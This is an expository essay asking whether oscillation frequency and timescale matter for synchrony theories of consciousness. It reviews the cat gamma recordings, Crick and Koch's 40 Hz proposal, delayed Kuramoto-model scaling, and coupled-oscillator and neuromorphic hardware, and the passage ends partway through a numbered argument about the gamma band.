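# Whether oscillation frequency and timescale matter for synchrony theories of consciousness

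## Synchrony, frequency and the question of timescale

Synchrony theories of consciousness link conscious experience to groups of neurons firing in step, usually at some tens of cycles per second. The frequency most often associated with these theories is 40 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Electronic circuits can also synchronize, and at far higher frequencies. An oscillator on a chip running at 1 gigahertz (GHz) completes a billion cycles per second, 25 million times as many as a 40 Hz rhythm in the cortex. Yet coupled oscillators of either kind can phase-lock, which means they keep a nearly constant distance from each other in their cycles.

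Anyone who ties consciousness to synchrony must therefore decide whether and how speed matters. Perhaps 40 Hz matters in itself. Perhaps it matters how long the brain takes to put a conscious moment together, or how fast it runs compared with the body and the world around it. Or perhaps only the pattern of which parts are synchronized with which others matters, and the same pattern at gigahertz frequencies would support consciousness equally well. The founding papers mostly leave this open, since brains were the only systems that needed explaining.

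### Oscillators, phase and the named rhythms

An oscillator is anything whose state repeats in a regular cycle, such as a pendulum, a population of neurons or an electronic circuit. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* (Gallotto, Sack and colleagues, 2017) describes an oscillating signal by its frequency (how many cycles it completes per second), its amplitude (how large the swings are) and its phase (how far it is through the current cycle). In scalp recordings, the amplitude depends on how many neurons fire, how often they fire and how close together in time they fire.

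Two oscillators are phase locked when the difference between their phases stays constant. Uncoupled oscillators with natural rates of 40 and 41 Hz are not locked, because the faster one gains a full cycle on the slower one every second, and their phase difference runs through every possible value. If they are coupled so that each pulls the other towards its own phase, and the coupling is strong enough to overcome the 1 Hz gap, the faster one slows and the slower one speeds up. With equal pulls, both settle at 40.5 Hz, and the one that was faster stays a fixed fraction of a cycle ahead, for example a twelfth, which is about 2 milliseconds at this rate. Two circuits with natural rates of 1 and 1.025 GHz can lock with the same lead of a twelfth of a cycle, which is about 0.08 nanoseconds at their shared rate. Neuroscientists also use "phase locking" for a signal that reaches the same phase each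 time a stimulus appears, but the synchrony theories concern the relation between oscillators.

*Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (Ahmed and Cash, 2013) recounts how the brain's rhythms got their names, which follow the order in which people noticed them. Hans Berger, who published the first human electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's voltage from outside) from 1929 on, saw a rhythm of 8 to 12 Hz while his fifteen-year-old son sat with his eyes closed. He called it alpha because it came first. When his subjects opened their eyes, a weaker rhythm of 14 to 30 Hz replaced it, and this became beta. In 1938 Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews suggested "gamma" for still faster waves, at 35 to 45 Hz, which they had not seen regularly enough to analyse. Theta waves are slower than alpha, at roughly 4 to 7 Hz, and the delta waves of deep sleep are slower still.

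The limits of the gamma band have never been firm. Ahmed and Cash put it at 30 to 80 Hz, Gallotto and colleagues at about 30 to 100 Hz, and *Macroscopic phase resetting-curves determine oscillatory coherence and signal transfer* at 30 to 150 Hz. A theory that made consciousness depend on "the gamma band" would be equally vague about which frequencies matter, which makes the band an unlikely basis for a law of nature.

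### The binding problem and the cat recordings

Synchrony entered the study of consciousness as a proposed solution to the binding problem in perception, which is how the brain combines features that it processes separately. Different areas of the visual cortex respond to different features of a scene, one mostly to motion, another to colour and shape. If a red ball rolls left while a green ball rolls right, neurons for red, green, leftward and rightward are all active, and the brain must somehow match each colour with the right motion. A dedicated neuron for every combination of features would solve the problem, but Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, call the number of combinations "simply too staggering". Stronger firing would not solve it, because even if all four groups fired harder, their activity would not show which colour goes with which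 motion.

Christoph von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the problem to the standard picture of the brain, which had no way to express relations between active cells. He proposed that cells representing parts of the same object fire in correlation, and that these correlations rapidly switch synapses, the junctions between neurons, between a conducting and a non-conducting state. When Crick and Koch wrote nine years later, nobody had yet observed these fast synaptic changes. But the idea of correlated firing as a tag survived, with cells for "red" and "leftward" firing together and cells for "green" and "rightward" firing together at other moments. This kind of tagging doesn't require a rhythm, at 40 Hz or any other frequency.

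In 1989 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer reported that neurons in the cat's visual cortex fired synchronously and rhythmically, in the gamma range, in response to moving bars of light. Later that year they and their colleagues compared sites 2 to 7 millimetres apart and found that neurons there could also fire in synchrony, with almost no lag. The neurons at the two sites could have separate receptive fields (the patches of the visual scene to which they respond), though they often preferred edges of nearly the same orientation.

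In the most important comparison, two groups of neurons about 7 millimetres apart oscillated at around 50 Hz with strongly correlated timing when a single long bar swept across both their receptive fields. When two shorter, separate bars stimulated the same neurons, the correlation was much weaker. The neurons and the features they detected were the same in both cases, but the features belonged to a single object only in the first.

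Singer (2021), in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, strengthens the case by describing recordings from a later type of experiment, in which two contours of different orientation overlap and move in different directions. The active neurons split into two groups. Neurons within each group fire synchronously, but the two groups are uncorrelated with each other at the scale of milliseconds. All the neurons raise their firing rates by the same amount, so spike counts alone would not reveal the division.

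Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, question whether the brain uses this signal. They object that gamma in the visual cortex varies strongly with the size and contrast of the stimulus, and that it is often weak, intermittent or absent in awake animals viewing natural scenes. They also point to a rival account in which neurons responding to the same object fire faster than the rest, with no need for precise timing.

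Singer responds by separating synchrony from oscillation. Early experiments used bars and gratings, which produce both synchrony and sustained oscillation, and many researchers came to treat the two as equivalent. In awake animals, he argues, synchronous firing comes in short, irregular bouts. Any accompanying oscillation tends to last only a few cycles, and simulated networks sometimes synchronize with no detectable oscillation at all. In his view the timing of spikes matters for information processing, while oscillations as such "likely convey no information". If binding can happen in a burst too short or too irregular to have a clear frequency, then it doesn't require 40 Hz or any other particular frequency. The remaining requirement is that spikes coincide to within a few thousandths of a second.

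### What Crick and Koch wrote about 40 Hz

In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch extended the account of binding to consciousness, restricting themselves to visual awareness. They proposed that attention selects one object in the scene, and that neurons in several areas that respond to its features then begin to fire in near-synchrony, which gives them a temporary unity. In their account, the oscillations activate working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds, and the person becomes aware of the object. They suggested more tentatively that there is also a more fleeting awareness of everything outside the focus of attention, which would not need this kind of binding.

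Their paper does not require a particular frequency, although it is the usual source for the idea that consciousness has one. "The main theoretical requirement is for correlated firing," they wrote, adding that oscillations now seemed the easiest way to achieve it. They gave the range of 40 to 70 Hz as an experimental finding, with the qualification "at least in the cat". They then adopted "40 Hz" as a label, and warned in the same sentence that the actual frequency "is not very precise and can vary between 35 and 75 Hz". They did not explain why neurons should prefer such rates, beyond saying that certain cells tend to oscillate there "for one reason or another".

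Crick and Koch do give the frequency a larger role in two passages. They thought that synchronized 40 Hz firing would have more effect than the same amount of random firing, partly because spikes that arrive together add up in the receiving cell, and partly because a 40 Hz rhythm might set off 40 Hz resonances elsewhere. The first reason concerns coincidence, while the second requires sender and receiver to share a frequency, which need not be 40 Hz. They also cited a report that a 40 Hz wave in the brain's response to clicks disappears when patients lose consciousness under anaesthesia. This is evidence about human brains as they are, and Crick and Koch called for much more of it.

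They also guessed that becoming conscious of something simple takes 50 to 250 milliseconds, and mentioned the view that attention jumps to a new place about every 60 milliseconds. A rhythm of 40 to 70 Hz completes about two to four cycles in 60 milliseconds, so even on their own account the "oscillation" that binds an object might be very brief. These too are estimates about brains. Near the end of the paper, they remarked that much of the mystery of consciousness might disappear once people could build machines with similarly complex and parallel activity and understand them in detail, but they didn't specify a speed for such machines.

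Later summaries define the hypothesis more narrowly. Gallotto and colleagues describe the "40 Hz hypothesis" as the proposal that synchronized activity specifically in the gamma band is a correlate of conscious perception. Researchers went on to test this narrower version, with mixed results.

### Communication through coherence

Binding by synchrony leaves unclear how firing in step affects the neurons involved. In 2005, Pascal Fries proposed a mechanism he called communication through coherence. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* describes its core idea, which is that a rhythm in a group of neurons alternates between phases of excitation and inhibition, and incoming signals have the most effect when they consistently arrive in the excitable phase.

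In rough outline, a gamma cycle begins when a volley of spikes from a sending area reaches a receiving area and excites its pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. The volley also activates local inhibitory neurons, either directly or through the pyramidal cells. These fire together and silence their neighbours for some milliseconds, so input arriving then has little effect. The receiver becomes excitable again as the inhibition wears off. If the sender runs at about the receiver's own frequency, its next volley arrives at this moment and gets through. Each volley thus sets when the receiver will next be excitable. If a second sender is out of step, its volleys keep arriving during the inhibition and largely fail to get through, even though the wiring is intact. The brain could therefore change which areas communicate from one moment to the next without changing any connections.

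*Phase-locking patterns underlying effective communication in exact firing rate models* gives a mathematical account of this, in which several input frequencies can lock the receiver, but each at a different phase. Inputs somewhat faster than the receiver's own rhythm arrive well before the inhibition and have a strong effect, while inputs close to its own frequency partly overlap with the inhibition and have less effect. In the model, small differences in the ratio of the two frequencies change how much input gets through.

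The absolute frequency of the brain's gamma rhythm also varies a good deal. Ahmed and Cash report that it shifts with the contrast of an image or the speed at which a rat runs, and that different parts of the primary visual cortex can oscillate at different gamma frequencies at the same time. Despite these shifts, communication through coherence can still work, but only between areas whose frequencies shift together, as they appear to in the first and second visual areas.

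Few direct tests of the theory exist. In *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, researchers made neurons in the cat's visual cortex sensitive to light and drove them with precisely timed illumination. Constant light produced strong gamma synchrony, and brighter light raised its frequency. When the light fluctuated randomly, the cortex preferentially passed on the coherent components of the input in the gamma range. Other results are less supportive. *I Can't Hear You Both at the Same Time*, a review of communication between brain regions, lists several studies that found no sign that the brain aligns its rhythms to stimuli in advance. It also notes well-founded doubts that every measure of coherence reflects aligned oscillations. Even if the theory is correct, it explains which signals get through, and it becomes a theory of consciousness only with the further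 premise that consciousness depends on this communication.

### Correlate, cause and constituent

That premise can take three forms, which writers on synchrony often conflate. One is that synchrony correlates with consciousness, meaning that the two occur together. Another is that synchrony causes consciousness, as striking a match causes a flame. The boldest is that synchrony constitutes consciousness, meaning that the experience is the synchronous activity, as the flame is hot gas reacting with air.

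Most of the evidence supports the correlational claim at best. Gallotto and colleagues describe a typical experiment, in which a volunteer looks at a stimulus so faint that they see it on about half the trials. Because the stimulus never changes, any difference in brain activity between "seen" and "unseen" trials correlates with the experience. If that difference is stronger gamma synchrony, it might be a prerequisite for the experience, such as a burst of attention that lets the signal through. It might also be the substrate, the activity that underlies the experience itself, or a consequence, such as storing what was seen or preparing to report it. Researchers usually cannot distinguish these possibilities with one such experiment. Besosa and colleagues raise the same worry about binding, since synchrony could result from the brain having already joined the features.

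To test whether a rhythm plays a causal role, experimenters impose it from outside, with flickering light or magnetic pulses, and see whether perception changes. A change would rule out the rhythm being merely a consequence of conscious perception, but the rhythm could still be a prerequisite rather than the substrate, because interfering with either would change perception.

Crick and Koch mostly made the modest claim that consciousness is correlated with a special type of neural activity, though they also gave synchrony a causal role in binding features and activating memory. Wolf Singer and Lucia Melloni go further. Closer to Truth's *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, a summary that Melloni checked in 2025, identifies consciousness with the large-scale synchrony of the brain in motion and proposes that the sense of presence may be "precisely what it feels like for large-scale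 neural systems to synchronize". It mentions gamma only as the band in which long-range synchrony "typically" occurs, often paced by slower theta rhythms.

The importance of timescale depends on whether synchrony correlates with consciousness, causes it or constitutes it. We can't infer from a correlation found in brains that all run at about the same speed whether it would hold in a system that runs at a different speed. If synchrony causes consciousness, its frequency matters to the extent that its effects depend on it, and a faster rhythm could have the same effects in a system whose other parts had sped up to match. If synchrony constitutes consciousness, we can't use its effects to decide whether frequency matters, so defenders of this view have to specify which features of synchrony make up the experience.

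### Four views of timescale

A thought experiment helps distinguish the possible answers. Imagine a network of electronic oscillators that copies a brain faithfully but runs 25 million times faster. Every oscillation period, delay and decay time is shorter by the same factor, so all the phase relations stay the same. The copy goes through a second of brain activity in 40 nanoseconds and a year in about 1.3 seconds. The thought experiment also assumes that electronics can in principle be conscious, so that only speed is in dispute.

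| View | What consciousness requires | Is the fast copy conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-frequency | Oscillation in a particular range of hertz, for example 30 to 100 Hz | No. Its 40 Hz rhythms now run at 1 GHz |
| Window | Integration over a particular duration, whatever the frequency | No. A window of 100 milliseconds has become one of 4 nanoseconds |
| Relative-speed | A suitable speed compared with the body and surroundings | Not with an ordinary body in the ordinary world; yes if these run 25 million times faster as well |
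| Relational | Only the right pattern of phase relations and relative timings | Yes, if the original is |

On the absolute-frequency view, the copy's slower rhythms cannot make it conscious, because they would speed up past the gamma range. Brain rhythms span a little over four orders of magnitude in frequency, and the speed-up is more than seven. Even the daily cycle of sleep and waking would repeat about 290 times a second, which is above the gamma range.

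The absolute-frequency and window views agree about this copy, but they disagree about a machine that oscillates at 1 GHz and combines events over 100 milliseconds. That machine meets the window view's requirement but not the absolute-frequency view's. It is not a faithful copy of the brain, because each window holds 100 million cycles, compared with four in a cortex oscillating at 40 Hz, so someone who holds the relational view could not infer from the brain's case that the machine is conscious.

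On the relative-speed view, whether the copy is conscious depends on what it is connected to. If it is connected to an ordinary camera, a flash of light lasting a fifth of a second is as long, relative to the copy's own activity, as 58 days would be for a person. If it has a simulated body and world that run at its own speed, the mismatch disappears, although nothing inside the copy has changed.

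The relational view has to explain away every figure in the neuroscience given in seconds or hertz, including the millisecond precision that Singer's version of binding requires. Its defenders would restate that precision as a fraction of a cycle. At 40 Hz, a millisecond is a twenty-fifth of a cycle, and in the copy the same fraction lasts 40 picoseconds.

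## What stays the same when a network of oscillators runs faster

Restating a millisecond as a twenty-fifth of a cycle makes sense only if a network's behaviour depends on the fraction of a cycle rather than the number of milliseconds. This is true in the standard mathematical model of synchronization, as long as everything in the network speeds up by the same factor. If only the oscillation frequency rises, the network can behave quite differently, mostly because signals take time to travel.

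### The Kuramoto model with a delay

In 1975 the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto described a large population of oscillators with one short equation for each. Yeung and Strogatz, in *Time Delay in the Kuramoto Model of Coupled Oscillators*, added a delay, since signals between neurons, lasers or chirping crickets do not arrive at once. Without noise, their equation is

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ(t − τ) − θᵢ(t))

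- θᵢ(t) is the phase of oscillator i at time t, as an angle. A full cycle is 2π radians.
- dθᵢ/dt is the speed at which that phase advances, in radians per second.
- ωᵢ is the natural frequency of oscillator i, the speed at which it would run alone. For a 40 Hz oscillator it is 2π × 40, or about 251 radians per second.
- N is the number of oscillators, and Σⱼ adds up the influence of all of them.
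- K is the coupling strength, also in radians per second. It is the most by which the whole network can speed up or slow down one oscillator.
- τ is the delay in seconds. At time t, oscillator i responds to the phase that oscillator j had at time t − τ.

The sine term pulls i's phase toward the phase of the signal from j. If the signal arrives with a phase somewhat ahead of i's own, the sine is positive and i speeds up, and if the phase is somewhat behind, i slows down.

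The model has no spikes or amplitudes, and every oscillator influences every other with the same strength and delay, unlike in the cortex. It also has no built-in scale. *In Sync* (Karimian, 2022), a thesis on gamma synchronization and vision, describes a related model with adjustable couplings and delays as a framework for neural oscillations at any scale of space or time.

### Speeding up every process

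Suppose the phases θᵢ(t) solve the equation, and imagine the same history running a times faster, so that the phases at time t are φᵢ(t) = θᵢ(at). Each phase now advances a times as fast, and the delayed phase θⱼ(at − τ) is the same thing as φⱼ(t − τ/a). The new phases therefore obey

dφᵢ/dt = aωᵢ + (aK/N) Σⱼ sin(φⱼ(t − τ/a) − φᵢ(t))

This is the original equation with all the natural frequencies and the coupling multiplied by a, and the delay divided by a. A network with these values goes through exactly the same sequence of phases as the original, a times faster, if it starts from the same phases. Because the delay makes the network depend on its recent past, the phases over the τ seconds before the start must also be the same, compressed into τ/a seconds.

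The argument also holds if we replace the sine with any other rule through which phases, voltages or chemical concentrations determine each other's rates of change, provided that every rate is multiplied by a and every delay is divided by a.

The pair of oscillators from the previous section, with natural rates of 40 and 41 Hz, makes a small worked example. For two oscillators without delay, subtracting one equation from the other gives the phase difference δ a simple equation of its own:

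dδ/dt = Δω − K sin δ

Here Δω is the gap between the natural frequencies. The pair locks when δ stops changing, which requires sin δ = Δω/K. This is possible only if K is at least as large as Δω. A lead of a twelfth of a cycle is 30 degrees, whose sine is one half, so in this pair K is twice the gap. After a small disturbance, the deviation shrinks to about 37% of its initial size in 92 milliseconds, or nearly four cycles. In the copy that runs 25 million times faster, the gap is 25 MHz and K is still twice the gap, so the lead is still 30 degrees. The deviation shrinks by the same proportion in 3.7 nanoseconds, which is also nearly four cycles.

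Any pattern of phase relations can therefore occur at more than one frequency, and the relational view is at least coherent. The derivation gives that view no further support. The speed-up does change durations in seconds and frequencies in hertz, and someone who thinks consciousness depends on one of those can accept all of the mathematics. The premise that only phase relations matter needs a separate argument.

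### Coupling, frequency spread and noise

In a large population, the natural frequencies are scattered around some average ω₀. A convenient assumption is that they follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with long tails:

g(ω) = (γ/π) / (γ² + (ω − ω₀)²)

The number γ measures the spread. It is the distance from the peak to the point where the curve has fallen to half its height. Without delay or noise, as *Correlations, fluctuations and stability of a finite-size network of coupled oscillators* (2007) derives, synchronization begins when the coupling exceeds the critical value

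K_c = 2γ

Below the critical coupling, the oscillators drift past each other, and above it a growing share of them lock. If the half-width γ of their frequency distribution is 1 Hz, the coupling K has to exceed the equivalent of 2 Hz. In the copy that runs 25 million times faster, γ is 25 MHz and K has to exceed 50 MHz. Whether the network synchronizes depends on K/γ, which has no units and doesn't change under a uniform speed-up.

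The same competition between coupling and spread in natural frequencies seems to operate in the brain. *Tuning Neural Synchronization* (Lowet, De Weerd and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on the mouse hippocampus in which theta rhythms at two ends of a strip of tissue ran at nearly the same frequency until the experimenters cut through the tissue between them. The two ends then ran at different frequencies. Their natural frequencies had differed all along, and the coupling had been holding them together. In a plot of coupling strength against the frequency gap between two oscillators, the region where they lock is roughly a triangle standing on its tip, known as an Arnold tongue.

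Karimian looked for this triangle in human perception. Volunteers had to find a rectangular figure in a texture of small striped patches. Higher contrast speeds up gamma, so differences in contrast between patches should spread the gamma frequencies of the corresponding neurons. Wider spacing between patches should weaken the coupling. A model of the visual cortex built on these two assumptions synchronized within a triangular region of conditions, and people succeeded at the task in a closely matching region. We would expect this match if the balance of coupling and frequency spread matters to vision, but the evidence is indirect because it compares a model with behaviour.

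Noise has to be scaled too. The full version of Yeung and Strogatz's model adds a random push to each oscillator's speed, whose strength D is defined so that the variance of the accumulated phase error grows by 2D every second. This noise acts like extra spread and raises the threshold to 2(γ + D). Since D is an amount per second, a uniform speed-up has to multiply it by a, which keeps the random drift per cycle the same. If each push is correlated with the ones just before it, the time over which they are correlated has to shrink by the factor a. The two histories then have the same statistics, though the individual pushes differ. If D stayed at its old value, each cycle of the copy would be 25 million times less noisy than each cycle of the original, and networks that are too noisy to synchronize might begin to do so.

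### Raising the frequency alone

"The same network at a higher frequency" can mean several things, and most of them are not a uniform speed-up. For example, multiplying only the natural frequencies of the 40 and 41 Hz pair by 25 million widens the gap between them to 25 MHz but leaves the coupling at the equivalent of 2 Hz, so the two never lock.

Suppose instead that both natural frequencies rise by the same amount, to 1 GHz and 1 GHz plus 1 Hz. Because the gap is still 1 Hz, the pair locks exactly as before if there is no delay, with the same lead of 30 degrees. A disturbance still takes 92 milliseconds to shrink to 37%, but that is now about 92 million cycles. The oscillation has left the gamma range, yet the phase difference evolves at the speed it would have in a brain. This change should matter a great deal on the absolute-frequency view, but it might not matter at all on the window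 view.

When signals arrive after a delay τ, even adding the same amount Ω to every natural frequency can alter the outcome. A rearrangement of the equation by Yeung and Strogatz shows that this has the same effect as keeping the frequencies and adding an extra phase lag of Ωτ to every signal, so a signal that used to arrive in step may now arrive half a cycle late.

### Delay as a fraction of a cycle

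The size of this effect depends on fτ, the frequency multiplied by the delay, which is the number of cycles that pass while a signal travels. A uniform speed-up doesn't change fτ, because f rises by the same factor by which τ falls.

A signal that takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two cortical areas oscillating at 40 Hz arrives 0.4 of a cycle late. Sound takes about as long to travel between two crickets 3 metres apart, but a cricket chirps only every 300 to 500 milliseconds, so the delay is 2 or 3% of a cycle. Yeung and Strogatz conclude that this delay is probably negligible. A signal in a wire might travel at half the speed of light. At that speed, it takes 67 picoseconds to travel 1 centimetre, which is about 0.07 of a cycle at 1 GHz, and 2 nanoseconds to travel 30 centimetres, which is 8 full cycles at 4 GHz.

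To see what such delays do, take identical oscillators without noise and ask whether they can all run in perfect step at some shared frequency Ω. Yeung and Strogatz find that they can if

Ω = ω₀ − K sin(Ωτ)

and that this state is stable if cos(Ωτ) is greater than zero. The first condition means that the delayed signals shift the common frequency. The second means that the delay, measured at this shifted frequency, must be within a quarter of a cycle of a whole number of cycles. Under weak coupling the shift is small, so delays between about a quarter and three quarters of a cycle make stable synchrony impossible. The same happens between 1¼ and 1¾ cycles, and so on.

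The 10-millisecond delay at 40 Hz falls into the first of these gaps. For any K below three eighths of ω₀, the equations have no stable synchronized state. Stronger coupling makes synchrony possible by slowing all the oscillators. When K is half of ω₀, they can synchronize stably at about 21 Hz, where 10 milliseconds is a fifth of a cycle. A uniform speed-up preserves all of this, including the failure to synchronize, but changing the frequency alone does not. With the delay fixed at 10 milliseconds, weakly coupled oscillators can synchronize at 20 Hz, but not at 50 Hz, and can do so again at 100 Hz, where the delay is exactly one cycle. *Effect of time delay on the onset of synchronization* (2010) reports a similar pattern for noisy oscillators, whose critical coupling varies periodically with their frequency.

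These results don't prove that distant cortical areas cannot synchronize at 40 Hz. The model gives every connection the same delay, whereas real networks mix short and long connections. The cat recordings also found near-zero lag between sites 7 millimetres apart. Karimian cites evidence that neurons can still synchronize when delays vary within a range. In the thesis's simulations, two groups of oscillators with only weak connections between them synchronized with each other when delays could adapt with experience, but not when only the coupling strengths could adapt. A brain might adapt its delays by adjusting the insulation of its nerve fibres.

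Very long delays cause a different problem, because the network can then synchronize at more than one frequency. For 4 GHz oscillators with a delay of 8 cycles and a K of a tenth of ω₀, the two conditions have three stable solutions, at about 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 GHz. The network's starting state determines which one it reaches. Small errors in frequency also matter more, because a rise of one sixteenth, from 4 to 4.25 GHz, turns a delay of 8 cycles into one of 8½. For some couplings and delays, Yeung and Strogatz find that a synchronized state and a completely disordered one are both stable. Delay can also change how synchrony sets in. *Bifurcations in the time-delayed Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators* (2018) examines a population whose natural frequencies cluster around two values. Without delay, this population synchronizes abruptly as the coupling grows, but even a small delay makes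 the onset gradual.

Engineers can also put delay to use. Real oscillators do not produce pure sine waves. Their signals contain harmonics, components at two, three or more times the basic frequency, which can distort the pull between oscillators. *Delayed Coupling Restores Ising Phase Dynamics in Physical Oscillator Networks* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this distortion by adding a delay to the coupling. A delay τ shifts the k-th harmonic by 2πfkτ, so a delay of a tenth of a cycle shifts the basic wave by 36 degrees and the second harmonic by 72, at any frequency. In the paper's networks of nine oscillators, performance was best around the delay that the theory predicted and fell off substantially on either side. The best delay in seconds is inversely proportional to the frequency, so the best fraction of a cycle stays the same.

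### Frequencies and locking times in hardware

Engineers build such networks mainly to compute with them. In an oscillator-based Ising machine, each oscillator settles into one of two opposite phases. The pattern of phases encodes an answer to a problem, such as how to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The machine runs faster when its oscillators settle faster, so several teams have studied how settling time depends on frequency.

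The most direct test comes from Chou, Bramhavar and colleagues (2019), in *Analog Coupled Oscillator Based Weighted Ising Machine*. Their circuit of four coupled oscillators, running at 50 kHz, settled in about 100 microseconds, or 5 cycles. When they lowered the frequency to 5 kHz by using larger capacitors, settling took about ten times as long, which is again about 5 cycles. This is what the rescaling predicts, but the test covers only four oscillators and a tenfold change in frequency, at frequencies where wiring delays have little effect.

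In *Electrical switching and oscillations in vanadium dioxide*, Pergament, Velichko and colleagues (2020) simulated a wider range of speeds. Vanadium dioxide switches abruptly from an insulator to a conductor when current heats it enough, and in a suitable circuit it switches back and forth indefinitely. In their experiment, two such oscillators with natural rates of 6.6 and 6.9 kHz locked at 6 kHz. In the simulations, they shrank the devices, which makes them faster, and kept the coupling capacitance at a tenth of each oscillator's own capacitance. The oscillators took about 17 cycles to lock at every size.

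*Convolution Inference via Synchronization of a Coupled CMOS Oscillator Array* (Nikonov, Kurahashi and colleagues, 2019) describes a chip made with CMOS, the standard technology of computer chips. It has 26 ring oscillators, which are loops of switching stages around which a signal circulates, with frequencies of up to 8 GHz. The paper gives the locking time as about 2.4ω₀/Δω periods, where Δω is the frequency shift imposed on the oscillators. The formula contains only a ratio of frequencies. For shifts of 14%, the locking range the paper calculates at 6 GHz, the locking time is about 17 periods, or just under 3 nanoseconds.

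Pollner, Török and colleagues (2025), in *VO2 oscillator circuits optimized for ultrafast, 100 MHz-range operation*, reached 167 MHz with a single vanadium dioxide oscillator, while earlier networks of the material ran at 2 kHz or 3 MHz. Their simulations include a case of rescaling. In their fastest circuit, the voltage builds up as a signal bounces dozens of times between a resistor and the vanadium dioxide, and shortening the distance between the two raises the frequency. When the team multiplied each frequency by the signal's travel time, the results for all distances fell on one curve. But the material also takes time to switch, and a shorter wire doesn't reduce that time. Once switching becomes the bottleneck, moving the parts closer together no longer speeds up the whole circuit in proportion.

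Larger networks bring further obstacles. *An Ising Hamiltonian Solver using Stochastic Phase-Transition Nano-Oscillators* (2020) estimates that unwanted capacitance would slow a vanadium dioxide network from about 500 MHz when it is small to 87 MHz at 100 oscillators. The oscillators' frequencies also vary, because vanadium forms many different oxides, and small variations in composition and grain structure make supposedly identical devices behave differently. Maher, Bernini and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Reproducible and CMOS-compatible VO2-based Oscillators for Brain-inspired Computing*, call this variability a main obstacle to building full oscillator networks in hardware. Most research had stopped at simulations or two coupled oscillators, which they attribute to the material's poorly understood switching and the difficulty of connecting several devices. Their improved recipe produced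 up to seven nearly identical oscillators.

The largest synchronized networks are made of spin Hall nano-oscillators, in which a current through a thin metal film makes the magnetization of a neighbouring layer rotate billions of times per second. Awad and Åkerman (2023), in *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains*, built chains of up to 50 oscillators and achieved complete, robust synchronization in chains of up to 21, at 10 GHz. Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators*, synchronized as many as 105,000. They packed the oscillators closer together, which strengthens the coupling (K in the Kuramoto model), and kept the array cooler and its temperature more even, which reduces the spread of frequencies (γ).

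| Hardware | Frequency | Oscillators | Cycles needed to lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanadium dioxide, Pergament and colleagues | 6 kHz | 2 | About 17 (simulated) |
| Inductor-capacitor circuits, Chou and colleagues | 5 and 50 kHz | 4 | About 5 |
| Vanadium dioxide, Pollner and colleagues | 167 MHz | 1 | Does not apply |
| CMOS rings, Nikonov and colleagues | Up to 8 GHz | 26 | About 17 (from their formula, for 14% shifts) |
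| Spin Hall chain, Awad and Åkerman | 10 GHz | 21 | Steady state only |
| Spin Hall array, Behera and colleagues | 26.2 GHz | 48,750 | Steady state only |

Frequencies in the table differ by a factor of about five million, while the known locking times all fall between 5 and 17 cycles. This is encouraging for the relational view, but none of these machines is a faster copy of cortex. On Singer's account, cortical oscillations tend to last only a few cycles, so a cortex that needed 17 cycles to lock (425 milliseconds at 40 Hz) would seldom lock.

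The hardware is also far too regular to reproduce cortical synchrony. The 26.2 GHz signal of the spin Hall array is only 25.3 kHz wide, about a millionth of its frequency. A rhythm that dies out after a few cycles has a width that is a sizeable fraction of its frequency. To reproduce cortical synchrony at 26 GHz, an engineer would have to add a great deal of noise and irregularity.

### Accelerated neuromorphic chips

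BrainScaleS, a family of chips developed in large part at Heidelberg University, is the nearest thing to a uniform speed-up of neural tissue. Each neuron on the chips is a small analog circuit whose voltage changes continuously, following equations like those of a nerve cell's membrane. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls this approach "physical modeling". Ordinary computers instead simulate neurons by calculating their states step by step.

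A neuron's voltage relaxes with a time constant equal to its capacitance divided by its conductance, typically several milliseconds in biology. BrainScaleS chips have much shorter time constants because they use small capacitors and comparatively large currents. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) gives a speed-up of 1,000 to 10,000 for both membranes and synapses. The first generation ran 10,000 times faster than biology, and the second, BrainScaleS-2, runs 1,000 times faster. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes a single BrainScaleS-2 chip with 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses. A network that oscillates at 40 Hz in biological time would oscillate at 40 kHz on BrainScaleS-2, and a day of activity would take 86 seconds. In *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated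 neuromorphic substrate* (2019), Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues value this speed because it lets them run long experiments quickly.

The chip only approximates a uniform speed-up. Its neurons and synapses are analog, but spikes travel between them over digital links, whose delays depend on different parts of the hardware. In a faithful copy, a 10-millisecond delay in the brain would have to become 10 microseconds on the chip, and this scaling isn't automatic. The chip also has only a few hundred neurons, a tiny fraction of the number in a cortex.

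The chips also cannot run at the brain's pace. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that, with such small capacitors and large currents, the circuits cannot reach the long time constants needed to interact with the world in real time. In *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) got round this by giving their artificial agents environments that were also several orders of magnitude faster than the biological originals.

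At these speeds, wire length is no obstacle, because a signal at half the speed of light covers 1.5 kilometres in 10 microseconds. In the imagined copy that runs 25 million times faster, the equivalent of a 10-millisecond connection has to deliver its signal in 0.4 nanoseconds, which limits the wire to 6 centimetres. A longer wire would make the signal late relative to the rest of the network, and the copy's phase relations could drift away from those of the brain.

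## Whether conscious perception needs the gamma band

Oscillators can keep the same phase relations at 40 Hz and at gigahertz frequencies, but conscious perception might still depend on the gamma range. Crick and Koch did not go that far. Later experiments gave others some reason to, and the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Conscious perception comes with more gamma synchrony than unconscious processing.
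2. The stimulus, attention and the need to report don't explain the difference.
3. So conscious perception requires gamma synchrony.

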